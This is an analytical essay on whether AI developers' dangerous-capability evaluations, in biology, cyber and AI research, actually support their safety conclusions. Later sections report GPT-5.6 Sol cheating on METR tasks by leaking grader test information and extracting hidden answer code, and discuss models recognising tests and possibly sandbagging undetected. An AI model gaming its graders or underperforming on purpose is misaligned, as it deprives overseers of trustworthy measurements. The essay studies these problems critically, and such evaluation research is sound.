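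Anthropic's biology argument relied partly on its repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That would be a good reason to clear Sonnet 4 if Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 was under the threshold, but it had just said that it could not be sure of this. Stein-Perlman also calls two of Anthropic's thresholds "absurd", one for its trial with people and one for the questions on biological weapons. A commenter on his review partly defended them, arguing that models do much better on current tests than in real work because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, and that a very high threshold corrects for this. But the commenter could not see why, on that view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and clear Sonnet 4.

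### The cyber claims

The professional challenges in OpenAI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player has to break into a system to find hidden text. Deep Research solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI claimed that its models could not "sufficiently" succeed at these challenges, but gave no figure for what would be sufficient. Its other reason is better, because a model that can't get through a simulated network without being given the solution code will probably struggle in a real one, provided that the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance.

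Anthropic's evidence is hard to interpret because there is so little of it. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. If the four are a random sample of such challenges, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 93%. For the three simulated networks, Anthropic published only the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had passed two. Stein-Perlman infers that Opus 4 did well.

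He does credit Anthropic, in a footnote, with a clearer argument about a different set of challenges, which involve exploiting flaws in running programs. Anthropic wrote that a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out attacks by itself or to be much help to an expert, since real systems are usually more complex and harder to break into repeatedly. This premise links a test to a threshold in a way that others can dispute, and premises of this kind are missing elsewhere. However, while failure on the challenges would be a reason to think that the model is safe, success would leave the question open.

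Stein-Perlman accepts that the scores on Google's cyber tests were low enough to suggest safety, and objects only that Google did not state its thresholds. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyber, set below the level of real concern, and that a revision within months might reach the higher level. The precursor premise therefore had some practical effect, though readers could not tell where either level was set.

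The more careful audit by Reed and colleagues supports Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the biology tests, since none of the three reports they scored stated what would have falsified its conclusion. They did not examine the cyber tests, so the criticisms of those tests depend on Stein-Perlman's reading alone.

### What the developers reply

The companies usually answer that no single test decides the outcome, and that experts weighing all the evidence together might do better than a mechanical rule. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that both of Anthropic's main competitors mix methods: OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind adds red-teaming, in which specialist teams manually try to get dangerous output from the model.

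Outsiders can see only part of what the experts weighed. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological testing, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers benchmarks the only tests whose published results outsiders can clearly interpret. In the spring 2025 biology reports, benchmark results often looked the least reassuring. The companies may have been right if unpublished expert testing was more reassuring, but the published argument doesn't support their conclusion.

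Companies also have reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The reasons for privacy justify withholding a transcript in which a virologist gets useful advice from a model, but they hardly justify withholding the benchmark score that would have changed the company's verdict.

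Stein-Perlman is unsure how much this matters. In a note under his review, he writes that he doesn't expect test results to affect the companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. He argues that the published reasoning is poor, but all six conclusions could still be true.

### The LAB-Bench reversal

In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Anthropic contradicted its own earlier judgement. In its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described its version of the LAB-Bench biology test as saturated for the purpose of choosing safeguards, and he quotes it as no longer considering the test "a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later, in its report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that the models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench, without mentioning its earlier judgement of the test.

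Anthropic's statement in February meant that a score below the threshold no longer showed a model to be safe. If that was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it should also have been true of the newer models taking the same test. Anthropic may have chosen different questions or moved the threshold in between, for instance, and either change might have made the test useful again. Stein-Perlman allows that some unexplained choices of this kind may be justified. But a reader who saw only the later report would have taken the LAB-Bench result as ordinary evidence of safety.

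The reversal made little difference for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards regardless. It matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared. The company had not explained which tests that decision depended on, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have been justified without LAB-Bench. A developer that can retire a test and bring it back without comment can also, even unintentionally, count the test only when the result is favorable.

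### From ruling out to precaution

By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had stopped trying to rule out the biological risk from its strongest model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, as a precaution, although it was still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. In July, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

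A rule-out argument needs sensitive tests, because a dangerous model that they miss would be released with little protection. A precautionary classification requires very little from capability tests, because the developer claims only that the model might be able to give such help and that the safeguards would prevent it. If the tests are too weak to settle the question, that is reason enough to apply the safeguards.

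If a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, it has to prove that its safeguards work. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that its safeguards would fail against half of all determined misusers. If the two are independent, a given misuser has a 5% chance of getting dangerous help. The chance is also 5% if the model is certainly dangerous and its safeguards fail one time in twenty. In the first case, an error in the capability tests could make the real figure ten times as high. In the second, such an error changes nothing, and the figure depends only on whether the estimate of one in twenty is right. The developer therefore has to show that its filters recognise dangerous requests, that users can't talk their way around them, and that nobody can steal the model.

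Precaution also burdens people who mean no harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added broad filters for biology, cybersecurity and the development of rival AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that about 5% of an ordinary user's queries trigger these filters. Many harmless biology questions sent users back to an older model, and Anthropic required users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Mowshowitz still defends the arrangement because he thinks the alternative was not to offer the public a model this strong.

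A developer that treats a model as over one threshold must still judge whether it crosses the next. Anthropic divides the biological and chemical threat into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In the June 2026 report on Mythos 5, the version of the same model with looser safeguards, Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Stein-Perlman had asked how much more uplift would have put o3 over the lower threshold, and the same question applies to Mythos 5 and CB-2.

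A commentary on the small news site gentic.news argues that this gap in measurement creates a bias towards the verdict "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels to counter it. Anthropic's decisions give the argument some support. The company had doubts about both thresholds, but assumed that the model had crossed the lower one and judged that it had not crossed the higher one. There could be a good reason for the difference, such as better evidence about CB-2. But a company also has more reason to want a "not crossed" verdict when crossing the threshold would require much more costly safeguards.

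### What would change the verdict in 2026

Anthropic's third policy has been in force since February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the report on Claude Mythos Preview, it puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes its basic design as flexibility plus the requirement of a "strong argument", which leaves the public relying mainly on trust. Under such a policy, a developer can respond to kinds of evidence that nobody foresaw, but it can also keep accepting small increases because no limit was set beforehand.

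Anthropic's reports have become easier to follow in one respect. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview groups the automated biology tests by the relevant threshold, CB-1 or CB-2, and lists expert red-teaming and trials with people separately. This partly answers the complaint that readers could not tell which tests mattered.

Anthropic still argues from comparisons between models, some of them sounder than others. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, it assessed that the model did not exceed the biological and chemical risk of Mythos 5, and therefore applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. This is sounder than the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic wasn't using it to avoid the stricter safeguards. But any doubt about whether Mythos 5 was under CB-2 also applies to Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise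 notes that the model does not advance the frontier set by the company's stronger models. That is useful evidence about how much Sonnet 5 adds to the risk, but not much evidence about whether the risk was acceptable before.

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes at length from the November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams used the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that someone without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' results, compared with 8.4 for results achieved with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

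One measure had nearly doubled in two months, while feasibility scores remained low. Anthropic concluded that the model was not over CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement made the difference, but he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance when one comes. The teams also reported problems with the software around the model, so the low feasibility scores may be partly due to the tools.

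Mowshowitz asks the same question about cyber. Anthropic's higher cyber tier is for models that can run whole operations by themselves, invent new means of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this tier, though it had essentially saturated one exploitation test and solved 341 of the 869 tasks in another, which includes some that cannot be solved. It is hard to tell from either score whether the model meets the tier's definition, and Mowshowitz admits that he does not know how to find the right answer either.

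### A threshold with a number in it

Automated AI research is different because part of Anthropic's threshold is a number, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In the report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally had not doubled the speed of its overall research progress.

Mowshowitz disputes this. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He also cites a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. He concludes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold and had to treat the model as having crossed it.

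His case has two weaknesses. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, although he considers them reasonably close. And the best estimate of 1.88 is under 2, so "probably not" would have been a fair summary of the figures. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds on the balance of probabilities, but under the precautionary standard it applied to Claude Opus 4 in biology, a one-in-three chance of being over the threshold would have been more than enough reason to treat the model as over it.

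The day after the release, Anthropic announced in an update to the registration document for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the stated acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. This doesn't strictly contradict its statement about Mythos 5.2, but anyone who read only the model report would have misunderstood where the company stood on its own threshold. Nobody could have caught this so quickly without a published number. Anthropic has no equivalent figure for biology, so a critic can ask what would have changed the verdict there but can't show that it should have changed.

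OpenAI came closer to stating such figures when it set numerical thresholds in advance for GPT-5.5 in biology, though the reasons for choosing those thresholds are open to dispute. GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber, so the argument for release depended on safeguards, much as it had for ChatGPT agent in biology.

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to capability scores. In the September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cyber evaluations. So Anthropic does revise its conclusions after unexpected events, but it had not told readers beforehand what would justify a revision.

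### Anthropic's advice on building tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The recommendations deal with a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities", but much of the advice also applies to dangerous-capability evaluations.

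Anthropic's central recommendation is to choose measures that capture the behaviour in question, a property researchers call construct validity. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan gives the company's example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on it but would not help a person in crisis. Anthropic also warns that results can depend on small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. This seems to have happened with the virology test, on which o3 and o1 tied until SecureBio used a harder format.

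Several other recommendations address ways a test can give a false result. Business Standard reports that Anthropic advises developers to use fresh test data, in case the model has seen the questions in training, and to watch for models that find shortcuts to a passing score. Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which a second AI model plays the user and adapts to the answers, and the tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. Capability tests have a similar scoring problem, because a user who gets nothing useful from the first answer can ask again.

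Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts, because such graders can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company. In February 2026, Anthropic used an AI grader to help check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", in dangerous-capability tests. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, and a researcher then reviewed those it had flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging, but the procedure gave no one a reason to look at any case the grader had missed. Anthropic conceded, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that subtle sandbagging which the model never put into words "could easily go undetected". Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model, but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and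 would not reliably give the right answer for the next one.

The margin of error on a score does not capture the uncertainty caused by evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's graders concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports, to the company's surprise, that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Both findings concern conduct rather than capability, and a model that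 recognises a biology test may still answer as well as it can. But if it answers badly because it recognises the test, the developer could wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

According to Ryan, Anthropic wants developers to start by defining, before testing, what they want to measure, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. All three steps would have improved the 2025 reports, but they don't require a developer to state, before it sees the score, which result would stop a release.

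## What happened when the tests were repeated or rescored

A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test. One way to find out is to repeat the test on the same model under better conditions. If another team gets a much higher score, the first team underestimated the model. A matching score is less conclusive, because both teams may have made the same mistake.

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* collects three cases in which a second score differed greatly from the first. The cases date from 2024 and 2025 and involve models that newer ones have long since replaced, so they are evidence about how developers tested, not about what current models can do.

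| Developer and test | Developer's score | Other score | What differed | Would the safety conclusion have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, buffer overflow tests | 0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 for the same model | Tools, room to reason, ten attempts | No, but the score no longer supported it |
| Anthropic, four RE-Bench tasks | 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 for an earlier Claude model | The testers and their set-up; Anthropic did not explain the gap | Probably not |
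| Google DeepMind, five RE-Bench tasks | About 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 0.72 for the same model | Google counted the best of many attempts | No, Google kept its verdict |

### Counting more than one attempt

A model can fail a task on one try and solve it on the next, so testers have to decide what counts as solving it. They can average the success rate over many attempts, or they can count a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@*k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

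pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten tries. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the chance is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred.

Whether the higher figure is right depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and whether the user can recognise a success. If a hacker has ten programs and nine do nothing while one breaks into the target, the hacker knows which one works. Somebody with ten sets of laboratory instructions, nine of them flawed, might need months to find the good one. AI research is often closer to hacking, because a researcher can immediately measure whether a change made a program faster. But automatic checks can also pass inadequate work. According to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written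 code changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. In a passage Stein-Perlman quotes, it reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. The rule therefore made sense as a safety margin even if no user would ever try ten times.

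In its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used averages instead. One test consisted of 42 programming tasks that would each take a software engineer more than an hour, with a threshold of 50%. Over 20 attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 tasks, or 23%. Averaging makes the figure more precise, but it still describes what to expect from a single attempt.

The model's score under the old rule cannot be inferred from the average. If the model solved the same few tasks every time and no others, it would still score about 23% with ten tries. If it had a 23% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them within ten tries. The 50% threshold lies between these extremes, so the choice of rule may have determined whether the model reached it.

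In another test in the same report, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the threshold at 20% of trials reaching a certain accuracy, and 4 of 30 (13%) did. A model with that success rate would solve the task at least once in ten tries about 76% of the time. Thirty trials are also too few to distinguish 13% from 20%, since the result is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%. Anthropic acknowledged that the score was close to the threshold.

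There is a fair argument for using averages, since Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could "reliably" do most of a junior engineer's work, and a model that succeeds one time in ten is not reliable. But Anthropic was using these tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability, and its old argument that a 10% success rate could soon rise much higher still applied in 2025. A few months earlier, it had listed taking the best of several attempts among the techniques that some of its tests had wrongly lacked.

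### Meta's cyber tests

The largest discrepancy comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that Meta's researchers published in April 2024. Models had to exploit security flaws planted in small programs. A computer generated most of the programs at random, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to find an input long enough to spill out of the memory reserved for it and overwrite a neighbouring value. It scored 0.5 for overwriting the value and 1.0 for replacing it with the right one. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on these tests.

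Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt contained a whole program and required the model to reply with only the answer, without written reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length and gave them a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program does with a given input. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked the result.

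| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The often-quoted rise from 5% to 100% thus reflects two changes, and the tools and reasoning mattered much more than the extra attempts. With Meta's prompt, every success was partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 no matter how many times the model tried.

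Meta's set-up also hid the difference between strong and weak models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.02 in Meta's paper, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo. With tools and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. The weaker model gained less because it could not use the tools well. This error is especially serious for a rule-out argument because the test underestimates the strongest models most. Meta's test had a sensitivity close to that of the useless test in the earlier calculation.

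Glazunov and Brand raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, from 0.26 to 0.72 (with tools and 20 attempts) by adding one sentence to the prompt saying that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Meta's prompt did not mention this, and neither did their own first version.

Some corrections lowered the score. In a second group of tests, the model had to make a program crash, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. Part of that rise came from better crash detection, which by itself doubled the score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs could be crashed in an easy way that Meta had not intended. After they fixed this, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

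Stein-Perlman calls Meta's reasoning that its tests ruled out dangerous capabilities "totally wrong", although he accepts that the model had no such capabilities. Glazunov and Brand support him on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities, as they thought models needed to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect a security researcher's daily work. The tests use short programs that always contain a flaw, whereas much of the real work is finding the right place to look.

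The charge against Meta needs some qualification. GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, and Glazunov and Brand did not test Meta's own Llama 3. Bhatt and colleagues had concluded that language models in general needed further work to become proficient at writing exploits. Meta assessed Llama 3 more fully in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024), using an extended set of tests and a trial with people.

High scores were as hard to interpret as low ones. Bhatt and colleagues had written that models reliably solving their tests would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Within two months, specialists had obtained a perfect score with GPT-4 Turbo on one set of the tests, but they did not see this as such a breakthrough.

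### RE-Bench at Anthropic and Google

The other two cases involve RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks that take human specialists several hours each. In one task, the model has to speed up a training program without changing its result. The model starts each task with a poor but working solution, which scores 0, and a good solution by a human expert scores 1.

Anthropic ran four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported an average score of 0.24, "well below human performance". According to Stein-Perlman, the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. The two testers' scores for the older model differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic described the improvement between models as within the noise.

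Anthropic disclosed that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may have been a good reason. Part of the gap may come from the number of attempts, because RE-Bench's original scoring method takes the best of several runs and Anthropic reported an average. Anthropic had described considerable effort on elicitation for its AI research tests, including tools, external memory and prompts revised after studying the model's failures, but the description did not indicate that another team would get more than twice the score.

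The conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the research threshold probably still holds. If METR's set-up had helped it as much as it helped the previous model, it would have scored about 0.54, still far from the expert solution, and RE-Bench was only one of four groups of tests. The description "well below human performance" is less well supported. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) compared models with human experts on six of the tasks, with eight hours for each. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet did substantially better than DeepSeek-V3. So at least some experts would have done worse than the model that Anthropic scored at 0.21.

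Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind changed its model's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts per task instead of one. Google explains the multiple-attempt method in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that required internet access. Following RE-Bench's original method, it allowed the model a total of 32 hours per task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and took the best result. For one task it used the average instead, because the model could not see its score while working and so could not have identified its best run.

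Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, exceeding them on two tasks. Google still concluded that the model had not reached its alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance. It argued that RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background, so AI systems would match people on them long before they could do the rest of a researcher's job. This argument is reasonable, and later results partly support it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 97% of the time in results that Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles from METR's data, using a pass mark for each task, yet Anthropic judged that model to be below its threshold for AI research.

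Google did not publish the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how close 0.72 came to it or how the new scoring changed the test. The test became much stricter if Google kept the old threshold when the score rose, but it may have become no stricter if Google raised the threshold too. The result was very important because Google had no dedicated tests for its higher threshold, at which AI might double the pace of AI progress. Because the model had not set off the RE-Bench alert, Google inferred that it had "likely" not reached that level.

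### How typical these cases are

None of the three discrepancies clearly overturned a verdict. The models seem to have been far enough below the thresholds that even a large scoring error did not change the verdict. A developer whose model is close to a threshold would have to show that its testing error is smaller than the gap between the model's score and the threshold.

These cases can't show how often such errors occur. Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" because too little information is public for a systematic analysis. His review is also the source for METR's 0.51 and for both of Google's averages. Nobody has an obvious reason to write about a repeated test that gives the same result, so the known cases are probably worse than average.

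Outside testing is scarce as well. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers were not involved. A developer that published a misleading score could expect nobody to check that particular test.

Many differences in scoring are small. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o. The model scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when it could reason in writing first, and 87.2% under the conditions used for the competing models. The difference was enough to make OpenAI look better in a close comparison but would hardly affect a judgement about danger. The large jumps on Meta's tests and RE-Bench came on tasks that require many steps, where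 a tool or a second try can turn a complete failure into a success. But format can also matter on a test made up only of questions. On the virology test, two OpenAI models tied in one format but not in another.

### How little a small test rules out

A test can also mislead because it has too few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on all four of Anthropic's network challenges may sound like strong evidence of inability. But if the true success rate on such challenges is *q*, the chance of failing all of *n* challenges is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

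*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With no successes in four challenges, the upper bound is about 53%. A model that can solve half of all such challenges would fail four in a row about one time in sixteen, so four failures do not rule out a 50% success rate at the usual 95% level. With no successes in 10 challenges, the upper bound is 26%. It falls to about 10% with 30 challenges and 3% with 100.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the four challenges were a random sample of the tasks that matter. According to Stein-Perlman, one was easy and three were of medium difficulty. Failure on the easy one is a reason to expect failure on harder ones, so in that respect the result is stronger evidence than the 53% bound suggests. But an attacker does not need to solve a random task, and if the four challenges happened to require skills the model lacked, it might still do well in a real network with different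 weaknesses.

Repeating the same few tasks still leaves uncertainty about both those tasks and others. In Google's tests of how well *Gemini 2.5* understood its own situation as an AI system, the model had 50 attempts at each of 11 challenges and failed every attempt at eight of them. Fifty failures put its success rate on each of those eight below about 6%, but they are much weaker evidence about a challenge Google didn't think of. Even on the same challenge, a model with a success rate just under 6% would succeed at least once in ten more attempts about 45% of the time.

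### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Newer models have made it harder to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

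GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR scored the same data in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
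|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR may underestimate the model if it counts cheating as failure, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Another run might also give different figures, because METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how much a model cheats.

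METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion, and an outside evaluation is a weaker check on a developer when it relies on scores the developer supplied.

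Cheating sometimes changes a score only slightly. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found nine more cases in Claude Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. BrowseComp is not a dangerous-capability test, but the correction shows that a developer can rescore its own results and publish the difference without being asked.

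### When the model recognises the test

Testers may find the traces that cheating leaves, but a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly may leave none, and its score will look like a weaker model's. To do this only on tests where a low score helps it, the model has to be able to tell those tests from others.

In November 2026, three researchers published a study in METR's *Notes* of 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Using AI agents as investigators, they found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often a model notices that the environment looks fake, or that the task is a honeypot, a situation set up to tempt it into misbehaving. This doesn't show that any of the models held back on the capability tests.

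Even the possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming makes a low score less informative. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models were over the threshold, and the test caught 90% of them. If one in five of these dangerous models recognised the test and did just badly enough to pass as harmless, the same test would catch only 72% of them and miss 56 instead of 20. With no change to the questions or scoring, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise from about 3% to about 7%.

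More tests might not lower it again, because they may have the same flaw. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems working against their developers, argues this about tests of whether a model could secretly undermine its own safety assessment. It considers these tests weak because models probably recognise them, may not perform at their best and could underperform on purpose without anyone noticing.

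Google's *Gemini 2.5* report argued that the risk of severe harm from deception was low, partly because the model failed most of the 11 challenges testing its awareness of its own situation. That argument was plausible for that model in 2025, but a year later METR reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. A model that knows that software will grade its work may look for weaknesses in the grader, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a few points to every result.

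Testers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers to find out what happened in a particular test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell a test from real use and its propensity to do so. A model may be able to tell the difference when asked but never mention it during a test, so a transcript without such a remark does not prove that the model was unaware. The team at Britain's AI Security Institute had the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models it tested, but not that of GPT-5. OpenAI did give METR the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

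## What trials with people show about the tests

Repeating a test can show that a developer underestimated a model's score, but not how much the model would help a person cause harm. Uplift trials measure that more directly, by comparing people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. Their results also show how far to trust cheaper written tests. If models that match experts on these tests make little difference to what people achieve, the scores are a poor guide to danger.

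Trials with people are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having run one. OpenAI had also run one earlier, at the time of GPT-4.

### Two studies from January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from GPT-4 users.

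GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on average and that of the students' by 0.25. Part of this gap may be because the experts had a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students lost time trying to get around the ordinary version's refusals. OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

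OpenAI's conclusion that the gain from GPT-4 was not statistically significant depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared five measures on five questions in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50, a difference was significant only if chance alone would produce one that large in at most one trial in a thousand. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

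Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test and needed no statistical correction. His case is good because the correction prevents false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that in this field a missed effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

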